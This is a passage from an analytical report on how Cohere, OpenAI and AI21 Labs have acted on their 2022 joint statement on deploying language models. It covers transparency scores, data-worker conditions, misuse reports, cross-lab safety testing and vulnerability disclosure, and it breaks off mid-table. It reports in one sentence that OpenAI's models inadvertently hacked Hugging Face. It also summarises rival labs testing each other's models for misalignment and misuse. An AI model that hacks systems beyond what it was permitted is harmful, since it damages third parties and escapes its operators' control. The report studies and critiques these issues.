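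A company's rank within one edition is a better guide, because every company faces the same questions. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, OpenAI fell from second in 2023 to fifth in 2025, while AI21 rose from fifth to first. OpenAI did worst on disclosing how it builds its models. It earned only one point on the first 29 indicators, for naming its web crawler and telling website owners how to block it. Anthropic disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did and more, so competition between the leading labs doesn't fully explain why OpenAI disclosed so little.

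Much less is known about Cohere, which scored slightly below average in 2023 and then twice declined to take part. Wan and colleagues list some of the reasons companies gave for declining, but not which company gave each one. One company said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a company selling to businesses. The results don't support the second reason, since the three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21, all sell mainly to businesses. The researchers scored six companies that had sent no report, but Cohere wasn't among them, so we can't infer from its absence in the 2025 edition how much it discloses.

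#### Why the score does not measure safety

After the 2024 edition, AI21 wrote that its high score "underscores the reliability of our generative AI models". The index cannot support that claim, because a company that publishes terrible test results gets the same point as one that publishes excellent results. A company can also get some points for explaining that it lacks a figure, for instance because the cloud company that trained its model has not shared the energy use.

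Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into responding. In 2025 the researchers sent each company its provisional result and discussed it with those that replied. AI21 gained 19 points this way, the most of any company, although its models didn't become any safer during those weeks.

AI21 beat OpenAI by 31 points overall in 2025, but the two tied on risks, with 60% of the available points each, and OpenAI led on measures to reduce harm, with 80% to AI21's 60%. Both got full marks for the topic that includes advice to developers on responsible use. AI21's lead came mostly from other topics. It earned 92% of the points for explaining how it acquires training data, against OpenAI's 8%, and 75% for basic information about the model, where OpenAI earned none. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* records, for example, that AI21 uses public text, licensed text, text generated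 by other models, and data from its own products with users' permission. Such facts matter for copyright and privacy, but a developer can't use them to estimate how often the model will write insecure code.

Companies have a reason to say less about their models' risks than about their abilities. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while a published weakness could later help a customer who sues. This is the main difficulty with recommending that companies document weaknesses, because those that do so most carefully may also give the best evidence to people who sue them.

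Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices* examined more than 150 documents to see what 13 organizations publish about the effects of their models after release, and found uneven progress. It also warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly have companies share information privately. A regulator may then know about a model's weaknesses while the developers who build on it do not, even though the joint statement was meant to warn those developers.

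## Staff diversity, outside input and the treatment of data workers

Cohere, OpenAI, and AI21 Labs recommended diverse teams and broad outside input to keep models from failing some groups of people. Their reasoning was roughly that a provider's tests find only the faults somebody thinks to look for. They also recommended treating workers throughout the supply chain with respect.

VentureBeat predicted that this advice would be the hardest to follow, citing Google's dismissal of the people who led its AI ethics team. Hiring staff with unusual perspectives can improve a model only if they can tell their employer about a problem without losing their jobs, and staff diversity figures don't show whether they can.

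### Whether people's backgrounds change a model's mistakes

People's experiences affect how they label text. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), researchers asked paid participants about their own lives, including any experience of marginalisation, before having them judge social media posts that might be offensive. The questions shifted participants' judgements of harm and widened the spread of their answers. A wider spread shows a developer that people disagree about a post, but not who is right. The researchers also warn that someone could use such questions to manufacture the labels they want.

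Labels from people with different views don't necessarily change the model. When OpenAI trained GPT-4 on people's judgments, its reward model predicted the average labeller's preference. If one labeller in ten recognises a post as an insult to their religion, the average will mostly reflect the other nine. A company therefore has to recruit labellers who disagree and also make use of their disagreement.

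When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI acknowledged a failure of the kind the statement had warned about. It said it had designed, built and tested its safety measures mostly in English and from a US-centric point of view. It expected mistakes as a result, such as classifying text as hateful when people in another culture would not see it that way. A more international team might have caught some of these mistakes, but so might a US team that paid for testing in more languages.

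All this evidence about staff is indirect. A direct test would compare models from companies that differed only in who worked there, and no such companies exist. The recommendation on teams is sensible, but it is based more on an analogy with labellers than on any measured effect on a finished model.

### What the companies say about their staff

OpenAI has removed a public promise to keep working towards "a diverse, equitable, and inclusive organization" from its website. In February 2025, People of Color in Tech's *OpenAI Removes Diversity Commitment Page From Its Website* (2025) followed up a TechCrunch report and found that the old page's address led to a page about "building dynamic teams", which mentioned people with "different backgrounds" but did not use the word "diversity". It was unclear when OpenAI had made the change.

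The reports of a removal are therefore accurate, but they don't show that OpenAI changed whom it hires. The new wording is closer to the joint statement, which also uses the phrase "diverse backgrounds" and doesn't mention equity or inclusion. Other technology companies were making similar changes. Digital Watch's *Google revises AI team’s mission statement, removing equity focus* links the trend to legal and political pressure from the Trump administration and suggests that federal contracts may have played a part. Google, which had supported the joint statement, said it would end its diversity hiring targets.

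In August 2026 a unit of OpenAI settled allegations of worker discrimination with the US Justice Department, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Settles Worker Discrimination Allegations With DOJ* (2026). A settlement does not establish that the company discriminated.

In an advertisement for a Chinese-speaking *Data Annotation Specialist*, Cohere calls a diverse range of perspectives "a requirement for building great products". This is close to the joint statement's reasoning, but a job advertisement only shows what the company says it wants. AI21's best-known published principles concern the behaviour of its models, so they don't help much with this question either.

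### Asking people outside the company

The clearest example of seeking broad input is Aya, a project organized by Cohere's research arm, Cohere For AI. Volunteers around the world wrote and corrected examples for training a multilingual model, which Cohere For AI then released for download. This was a large change from Cohere's earlier English-only training.

*Aya Model* (2024) reports 2,997 participants from 110 countries. They produced about 204,000 pairs of prompts and answers, written by native speakers of 65 languages, or roughly 3,100 pairs per language. The researchers trained on every language except Wolof and classed 30 of the remaining 64 as low-resource, meaning that little text is available for training a model in them.

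*Aya Dataset* (2024) gives a different count, crediting 2,007 contributors, also from 110 countries, for the larger Aya Collection. Some of the 2,997 may have signed up without contributing anything that the researchers kept, but this is a guess. The collection has more than 513 million examples in 114 languages, but the number of examples is a misleading measure of how much consultation took place. Most of them come from applying templates to existing datasets and from translating 19 datasets into 101 languages, and people wrote only a tiny fraction.

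Aya fits the recommendation better than an ordinary survey does, because its participants changed the model's training data. A volunteer who speaks Yoruba can correct an awkward Yoruba answer that an English-speaking engineer would never notice. But the number of volunteers doesn't show how well the model works in each language. The project is also slightly at odds with the advice on labour, because the volunteers did work similar to what Cohere pays annotators to do. In return, the volunteers got a dataset that anyone may use, including people building models for their own languages.

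OpenAI has consulted the public on a different question, how its models should behave. In May 2023 it offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI systems. In August 2025 it published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world and changed some of the written rules for its models in response. A survey of that size can measure broad opinion reasonably well, but it will include very few members of any small group, and models are most likely to fail for small groups. Asking people which rules they prefer is also a poor way to find out what a model gets wrong.

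AI21 has mostly sought outside input from institutions. Its *AI Code of Conduct*, which lists 60 kinds of behaviour for the company's models to avoid, cites work with the OECD, Stanford's testing and transparency projects, and Haize Labs, a company that tests AI systems. These experts are less likely than the Aya volunteers to know how a model fails a particular community.

### Sama's work for OpenAI, 2021–2022

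The best-documented case about labour at any signatory's supplier is from Kenya. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME magazine investigation, drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four workers.

OpenAI wanted software that could detect toxic text, to filter ChatGPT's answers and to clean the training data of later models. Building it required examples labelled by people. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total with Sama, a San Francisco firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. From November 2021 it sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture in graphic detail. Around three dozen workers in Kenya read and labelled the passages, split into teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

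OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Most of the labellers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, and could earn commission for speed and accuracy. Sama disputed several parts of the workers' account:

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages to label in a nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
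| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and two workers were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

Sama said the $12.50 rate covered infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of quality analysts and team leaders, as well as the workers' pay. But the pay was low even by Sama's figures. At the time, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, slightly more than the bottom of Sama's range (though the minimum may be before tax).

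All four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse, and called the experience "torture". One worker also said Sama's managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual counselling. Four accounts from a workforce of about three dozen can't show how common such harm was, and those who suffered most may have been the most willing to talk to a reporter. The evidence on pay is stronger because it comes partly from payslips and contracts.

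OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers had contributed to the detection tool. It said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. OpenAI's "previous understanding" had been that workers could get individual counselling, that their exposure to explicit material was limited, and that they could opt out of any work without penalty. This reply implies that OpenAI had relied at least partly on what it believed Sama was doing.

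#### How the contracts ended

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project for OpenAI, collecting violent and sexual images. It delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50. According to a billing document, the batch included images in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added instructions referring to illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI said that there had been a miscommunication, that it had never wanted such images, and that it had not opened the files.

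Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. The workers say their managers gave them another reason, the bad publicity from a TIME investigation into Sama's moderation of Facebook posts. On 17 February, three days after that story came out, Sama's chief executive told senior staff the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Most labellers moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work, however unpleasant, was "a way to provide for our families".

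Sama delivered the last labelled text in March 2022, more than two months before the joint statement. The case is therefore evidence of conditions at one of OpenAI's vendors shortly before OpenAI told other companies to hold their own vendors to "well-specified standards", not of a breach of that advice. The public learned of the case only in January 2023, when ChatGPT, with the detection tool built in, was already famous.

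The statement's one concrete example is that labellers should be able to opt out of a task. OpenAI said it had understood that labellers at Sama could do this. The Kenyan project may have led to the example, but the right to refuse disturbing work was not a new idea in 2022.

### Why the right to opt out is not enough

Sama's bonus shows a weakness in the example. It made up almost 30% of a labeller's combined basic salary and bonus. If workers lost it by moving to other material, as they did when the project ended, opting out was expensive even if Sama allowed it.

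Researchers found a similar problem when they asked crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs online, about tasks with disturbing content. One worker quoted in *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) had agreed to a task, found part of it far too distressing, and felt there was "no option than to complete it". Some workers and some task designers favoured partial pay for people who stop partway, whose answers up to that point the designers could still use.

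Several workers in the study suggested raising pay to $30 to $50 an hour, but some designers worried that a high rate would draw people into tasks they would otherwise avoid. One designer proposed not advertising the extra pay for severe material, which would reduce the temptation, but workers would then know less about the job they were choosing. Solving this properly would require raising pay for all data work, so that nobody needs to take on disturbing tasks to make a living.

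Pay was often very low in 2022. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), published in the same month as the statement, cites a median of about $2 an hour for crowdworkers on two large platforms. Surveys found that for every paid hour, workers spent another 18 minutes on unpaid work, such as searching for tasks. Many had also signed confidentiality agreements that barred them from discussing disturbing material, even to get support.

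The three companies could have pointed to an existing standard, Partnership on AI's *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services* (2021), which describes how AI developers could improve conditions for people who label data. OpenAI belonged to the Partnership, according to Perrigo. The group has since added *Protecting AI's Essential Workers*, which introduces guidance on dealing with vendors and a template for disclosing how a company treats these workers.

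### OpenAI's standards and its contractors since 2023

OpenAI became more specific after the TIME investigation. At GPT-4's release two months later, it said every annotator could opt out of any task they found unpleasant, received a market wage, and had ways to raise objections. For sensitive material, it used vendors' tools such as mandatory breaks and blurred images. It also said it had introduced regular wellness surveys for vendors' workers.

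These protections now appear in OpenAI's *Supplier Code of Conduct*, updated on 15 October 2026, in a section on companies that provide data workers. These companies must tell applicants about psychologically unsafe work during recruitment and let workers pause, decline or escalate such tasks without retaliation or the loss of "legally owed pay". They must also provide breaks, limits on exposure or task rotation, and confidential mental health support where workers need it, and they may not require unpaid work. An earlier version of the code existed by January, since OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) refers to it.

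The code is much more detailed than the joint statement and deals with most of the complaints from Kenya, except those about pay. It requires "fair compensation" and compliance with minimum wage laws but sets no rate above the legal minimum. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, so a supplier could probably argue that $1.50 an hour met the rules. "Legally owed pay" may not include a bonus for explicit material, in which case opting out could still cost a worker nearly a third of their income.

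Under its supplier code, OpenAI can audit suppliers and takes anonymous reports from their workers, including temporary and platform workers. The code doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing the results, so outsiders mostly rely on journalists to learn how it works in practice.

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, found that hundreds of contractors, a much larger workforce than the one in Kenya, read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's answers, partly to make it flatter users less. They choose their tasks from a dashboard and are instructed to escalate any that raise safety concerns or contain personal information. Both give them some control over what they read, but they see a conversation only after selecting the task, so they may not know what they are choosing.

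OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document described in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Some work through Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models. Several lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Mercor said its contracts prohibit this and that it removes anyone it catches.

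Firing people for breaking a clear rule is not disrespectful in itself, and answers written by another model would defeat the purpose of paying people for their judgment. The method of catching violations is more questionable. Reviewers had to look for signs such as repetitive wording or very fast work, and their instructions forbade them to tell workers why they were suspected. This makes cheating harder to hide, but workers who are wrongly accused also have a harder time defending themselves. OpenAI's code now asks suppliers for "transparent" quality expectations and requires them to disclose automated checks. Neither provision clearly covers this case, and the October update came after the report.

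Poor morale can damage the models too. One dismissed contractor told Cox that the work brought "no joy". Another person, who had trained models for various AI companies, admitted to sometimes choosing the worst answer on purpose. One such rater among hundreds will have little effect, but the risk gives companies a selfish reason to follow the advice on labour.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and TechEquity, reports low wages, unpaid training and a lack of mental health protections among US data workers. Its findings concern the industry and do not show that OpenAI's suppliers treat people this way.

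OpenAI's published standard follows the recommendation closely, but a serious documented case dates from before it signed the joint statement. The later reports give reason to question how its contractors work, but they don't establish that a supplier denied anyone the right to decline a task.

### Cohere and AI21

Cohere hires some annotators directly and states its terms unusually clearly. Its *Data Annotation Specialist* advertisement for safety work warns applicants that they may see sexual, violent or psychologically disturbing material. It offers $40 an hour in the United States, including $10 in hazard pay, or 45 Canadian dollars, including 15 in hazard pay. The American rate is in the middle of the range that workers suggested in *Worker Discretion Advised* and many times what Sama paid in Kenya, although living costs differ greatly between the two countries.

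The hazard pay creates the same pressure as Sama's bonus, since it makes up a quarter of the American rate and a third of the Canadian one. But the base rate of 30 dollars in either currency is high enough that a worker could more easily afford to refuse hazardous work. However, Cohere engages these workers as independent contractors and warns in its *Data Annotation Specialist* advertisement for general work that continuous work is not guaranteed. Someone who declines tasks might reasonably fear being offered fewer.

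Cohere also uses outside vendors, whose workers' conditions are harder to judge. The University of Toronto's *Safety Operations Lead* listing, for a job at Cohere, says the new manager will make sure vendors meet the company's "rigorous standards". In its statement on modern slavery, Cohere says its supplier code requires suppliers to comply with labour and human rights laws and to pass these obligations on to their own suppliers. The joint statement set a higher standard than obeying the law. Cohere may hold its labelling vendors to more than the legal minimum, but these public documents don't show whether the vendors' staff can opt out of a task. They contain no evidence of a breach and only partial evidence that Cohere follows the joint statement's advice.

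There is even less evidence about AI21. In its *Content Evaluator* advertisement, AI21 Labs seeks part-time linguistics students to find patterns of errors in its models' language. The work described is mostly analysis of grammar and meaning, which is unlikely to be traumatic. The advertisement doesn't show how AI21 treats people who label harmful text, or whether it uses vendors for that work, so any verdict would be guesswork.

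## Publishing lessons and sharing them between providers

In the joint statement, Cohere, OpenAI, and AI21 Labs also ask providers to "publicly disclose lessons learned" about the safety and misuse of language models, so that good practices spread and the industry keeps improving them. A provider that has caught a new kind of spammer can save others months of work by describing what happened. Of the three companies, only OpenAI has regularly published such lessons.

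### Why companies publish too little

When a company publishes a lesson, its competitors get much of the benefit without the effort of discovering it. Finding out that a safeguard doesn't work can take months of staff time, but a competitor can read the result in an afternoon.

Publishing lessons may also require a company to admit a mistake. In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, the company behind the BigScience project. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. Other developers can learn from that admission, but OpenAI's critics can also quote it.

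Publishing details can also help people who misuse models. In 2025 OpenAI described a scam network that had asked ChatGPT to remove the long dashes from its text. People online had been discussing these dashes for months as a sign of machine writing, and OpenAI concluded that the scammers knew about the discussion. AI21 is developing technology to label or trace AI-generated content, but it declined to give details in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) because disclosing them could make the technology less effective.

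Danger to the public is a better reason to withhold details than competition or embarrassment. But a company can cite danger when it is really worried about its reputation, and outsiders who haven't seen the details can't tell the difference.

### OpenAI's lessons of March 2022

OpenAI published the best early example of the practice on 3 March 2022, three months before the statement. The post covers nearly two years of selling GPT-3 through an API, during which OpenAI detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model.

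OpenAI had expected people to use GPT-3 for misleading political content and Codex for malware, and had designed its rules and detection systems accordingly. The misuse it found was much more varied, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI admitted that it had sometimes been slow to act because it had no clear policy.

The most useful lesson is that limiting the length of the text OpenAI's models could generate had little effect on violations of its rules. OpenAI had set the limits because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It learned how little the limits did from a pilot study of longer texts with a small number of customers. OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater risk.

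A competitor with a similar limit could have dropped it and worked on something else. But OpenAI gave no figures, and the customers in a small pilot were probably more trustworthy than the average developer, so a competitor would have been wise to run its own trial first.

According to the post, OpenAI introduced rate limits to reduce spam and misleading content, but they unexpectedly also helped customers control their spending. This is relevant to providers that worry such limits will annoy their customers.

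OpenAI had also run several internal studies of its models' impact on society and acknowledged that they often "raised more questions than answers". It said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. Its public series of misuse reports began only in February 2024 and consists mostly of case studies.

#### Links to the joint statement

OpenAI also wrote in the March post that it was discussing many of these issues with other companies that deployed language models, which may be how the joint statement began. It didn't name the companies, but Cohere and AI21 are obvious candidates.

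Both texts mention rate limits and reviewing customers' applications, and both say that their advice is based on providing models through an API but may also help developers who release their models openly. In a footnote, OpenAI called the mental health of people who label toxic text an industry-wide challenge, which anticipates the statement's advice on labour.

In the acknowledgements of its post, OpenAI thanked Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani, two of the Stanford scholars who wrote CRFM's post in May, for feedback on its post and related work. Liang later supplied the most reserved of the five quotations supporting the joint statement, so OpenAI had consulted at least one of the statement's supporters before its release. The overlap suggests that OpenAI's experience shaped much of the text, although it doesn't show which company proposed which recommendation.

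### OpenAI's misuse reports

OpenAI published at least 11 reports on misuse between February 2024 and October 2026. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, links to eight earlier ones. OpenAI published two more in August 2026, one about a Russian influence campaign and one about the Cambodian scam network that WhatsApp had helped it find. Some earlier reports cover about seven cases, while those published since June 2026 cover one or two each.

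The reports are most useful to others when they describe a pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides scams into three steps, which it calls the ping, the zing and the sting. The scammer makes contact, stirs up a strong emotion such as love or fear, and then asks for money.

One network, probably in Cambodia, followed this pattern with a fake dating agency for Indonesian men. It placed social media ads aimed at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to the messaging service Telegram. There, staff using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of "missions", each more expensive than the last. OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it relied mainly on what the scammers had typed and could not verify their claims.

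An advertising platform could use this account to look for similar ads, a bank to look for the rising payments, and another model provider to check whether any of its customers was running such a receptionist.

OpenAI also found that using machine-written text did not determine whether an operation succeeded. Some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, probably because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular than others. This suggests that companies should investigate the people and accounts involved instead of just looking for AI-generated text.

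A case from October 2026 supports this. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives appeared to control. The centre hired people in Latin America who seemed not to know whom they were working for. They apparently did much of the published research themselves, so a detector of machine-written text would have missed most of it.

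#### Whether other companies use the reports

At least one provider's report has helped a competitor. In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial influence operation that had used its model, Claude, to run campaigns for several clients. OpenAI linked the operation to an actor it had disrupted the year before, and credited Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" for the discovery.

OpenAI has also learned from security companies. Proofpoint and Volexity had published reports on hackers who sent phishing emails. When OpenAI investigated a group of Chinese-language accounts, it found that someone had registered at least one with an email address reportedly used to send phishing emails.

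Other developers now publish similar reports, including Google and Anthropic, which both supported the joint statement. OpenAI welcomed their threat reports in June 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.

The public versions leave out some of the most useful material. In the malware cases of October 2025, OpenAI shared "relevant indicators" with unnamed industry partners. Indicators are typically details, such as web addresses, that identify a particular attacker. Keeping them private makes sense, since the attacker could otherwise change them. But a small provider that isn't a partner learns only how the operation worked, not how to recognise the people behind it.

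#### Choosing which cases to publish

OpenAI decides which cases to publish, and some suit its interests. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that complained on X about AI data centres raising household electricity bills, often with links to genuine news stories. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity, and acknowledged that the campaign was exploiting existing public concerns.

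OpenAI depends on data centres, so it gains if people associate criticism of them with a foreign government. The findings may still be accurate. But other providers learned less from this case than from the dating scam, and a company that picks its own examples will be tempted to pick those that support its arguments.

The misuse reports also differ from the March 2022 post in that they usually describe OpenAI's successes, such as banning a scammer, whereas the post described a safeguard that had failed and rules that had come too late. Other providers probably need accounts of failures more, but companies have less reason to publish them.

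### What Cohere and AI21 have shared

Cohere does not seem to have published any comparable misuse reports. Its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework (Cohere, 2025) lists transparency and work with outside groups among five components of the company's approach to risk. A framework like this describes how a company intends to manage risks, so other providers can't learn from it what went wrong in practice.

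AI21's 2025 report under the Hiroshima process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI, is not much more informative. AI21 answered five different questions with nearly the same paragraph, saying that it publishes research and "regularly" engages with competitors on finding and reducing risks. One of the five questions was whether the company reports incidents publicly, and its answer mentions no incident. AI21 says that it keeps an internal log of reported issues and uses incident reports, so it has relevant experience it could share.

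AI21 has published at least one useful lesson about training. *Jamba 1.5a* (Boettcher, 2025) describes extra safety training for one of AI21's models and includes a section on why the model's score on Arena Hard, a general test of how well models answer difficult requests, dipped afterwards. It also discusses how the model's refusals affected the scoring. Another developer planning similar training would want to know about the drop, and a company that cared only about advertising would have left it out.

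OpenAI has far more users than Cohere or AI21, so it will find more misuse. Cohere and AI21 sell mainly to businesses and may see few romance scammers. They could still say what kinds of misuse they see, since other companies with similar customers would learn more from that than from a report on ChatGPT.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic shared knowledge in a different way, by testing each other's publicly available models. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that the companies looked for invented facts and for misalignment, which is when a model does not behave as its developers intended. Both published their findings on 27 August.

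OpenAI tested two Claude models, and Anthropic tested four of OpenAI's. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated attempts at misuse.

Testing by a competitor solves part of the embarrassment problem, because a competitor has little reason to hide faults in someone else's product. The GPT-4.1 result was particularly useful because OpenAI had released that model four months earlier without a system card, so some of the public evidence about its safety came from a rival. Anthropic's finding about o3 is fairly credible because it was unflattering to Anthropic.

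The exercise had limits. Each company knew the other would publish results on its models, which may have encouraged both to be polite. They also tested models that were already available, so any warning would have come after release. Cohere and AI21 did not take part, although smaller companies might benefit more from a second set of tests than OpenAI did.

### Later joint bodies and commitments

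OpenAI and Cohere joined several later efforts to set common standards, but AI21 mostly did not. In July 2023 OpenAI was among the first seven companies to make voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, and Cohere followed with a second group that September. Both also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, along with 14 other companies. AI21 was not part of either the White House or the Seoul commitments.

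Nationality doesn't easily explain AI21's absence. Cohere is Canadian and joined the White House commitments, and the Seoul signatories included companies from Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Perhaps nobody invited AI21, or it declined. Its report under the Hiroshima process shows it was willing to take part in at least one international scheme.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, is more directly about sharing knowledge. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023. All four had either written or supported the joint statement a year earlier. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, but Cohere and AI21 were not members at the end of that year.

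The Forum publishes technical reports, but its members can also exchange information in private. This probably makes them more willing to discuss dangerous or embarrassing findings. It also means that Cohere and AI21 Labs, which joined OpenAI in recommending public disclosure, may not have access to what OpenAI tells its larger competitors.

### How OpenAI and Cohere scored on the White House commitments

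The White House commitments are more specific than the joint statement. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company shares information with other companies. It scores all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in 2024.

Two researchers scored each answer separately, and the whole team settled any disagreements. A company got a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked.

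| Commitment | OpenAI | Cohere | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking their own models to find faults | 100% | 33% | 35% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 100% | 25% | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 67% | 0% | 17% or 23% |
| Encouraging outsiders to report faults | 100% | 0% | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 71% | 71% | 64% |
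| Research on risks to society | 75% | 50% | 55% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 35% |
| All 30 questions | 83% | 43% | 53% |

OpenAI had the highest total of any company, while Cohere was below average. Cohere's total is somewhat inflated, because four of its 13 points were for marking AI-generated audio and images, and companies that made no such models got these points automatically. Cohere, which mainly sells text models, was probably one of them. If that commitment were excluded, Cohere would have scored about 35% and OpenAI 81%.

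The joint statement calls for public disclosure, but Wang and colleagues scored information sharing mainly on what a company shares beyond what it tells the public, for example through the Frontier Model Forum or an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. OpenAI's full marks for information sharing are therefore only limited evidence of whether it followed the statement. Their closest measure of public disclosure is public reporting, on which OpenAI and Cohere tied.

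Cohere and OpenAI lost points there for different reasons. Cohere did not report safety evaluations or the adversarial testing behind its decisions to release models. OpenAI reported both, but it got no point for reporting significant limitations specific to its main model or for stating which uses were appropriate. OpenAI had a larger safety programme to report on, but Cohere gave customers some practical information that OpenAI did not.

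#### What the scores can show

The study measures what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Except for the public reporting commitment, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, so a zero can simply mean that a company published none. A company may also have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights.

The two scorers initially agreed on only 75.6% of the answers, partly because the commitments were vague and the White House had not defined phrases such as "protecting children". Wang and colleagues gave credit for a positive step even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. They also give the average for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 23% in another. These problems don't change the conclusion that OpenAI disclosed much more than Cohere, but a difference of a few points between two companies means little.

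The scores also can't show that the commitments changed anything. The first group of signatories averaged 69% and the second 45%. Both had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better.

They recommend that each company publish a report six months after making a commitment, saying what it did and whether it would have done so without the commitment.

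### When withholding is reasonable

Specific findings are harder to handle than general warnings, which companies can publish without revealing much. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies said organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December, the companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and did not immediately threaten the public. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries.

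Most of this is compatible with the 2022 recommendation, which covers lessons about the safety and misuse of language models, not everything a model discovers. OpenAI and Anthropic did publish the lesson for other developers, which is that models can now find such weaknesses, so developers should test for this ability before release and make it harder for users to exploit.

They also told the public that organizations should move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. Organizations can do this without knowing exactly where the weakness is.

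Anthropic had been more open in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and the other is a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so there was little reason for secrecy. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought this was an ideal time for public attempts to break cryptography, because experts were still choosing the new methods and would gain confidence in those that survived.

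A reasonable rule would be to publish what people need to protect themselves, and to withhold what mainly helps attackers until defenders have had time to act. The December statement mostly fits this rule. OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the affected algorithms. Naming them would have shown attackers where to look, but it would also have helped an organization with hundreds of systems decide which to replace first.

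The lack of a timeline is harder to defend. A timeline might reveal something about how quickly the models work, but without one, outsiders can't check that the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly". The companies also gave no date for publishing more, although security researchers who find a software flaw often do.

Saying so little also had a drawback. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two official notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. A clearer explanation on the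 first day might have prevented some of the confusion without revealing how to carry out an attack.

OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the new cryptography by the first half of 2027. Other organizations may take longer, so the companies could reasonably keep the methods secret beyond that date. Other developers already need to know which safeguards stop a model from helping with such attacks, and the companies could probably share at least some of that information sooner.

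## Applying the recommendations to models with open weights

Most of the evidence so far concerns models that stay on the provider's computers. The joint statement grew out of selling access to such models, but Cohere, OpenAI, and AI21 Labs presented it as "applicable to any organization developing or deploying large language models", which includes those that publish their weights. Five of the seven recommendations carry over fairly well to open-weight models. The other two, on usage rules and their enforcement, depend on the provider being able to deny a customer access, which is impossible once that customer has a copy of the model.

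### What changes when anyone can run the model

| Recommendation | Effect of open weights | Who can still act |
|---|---|---|
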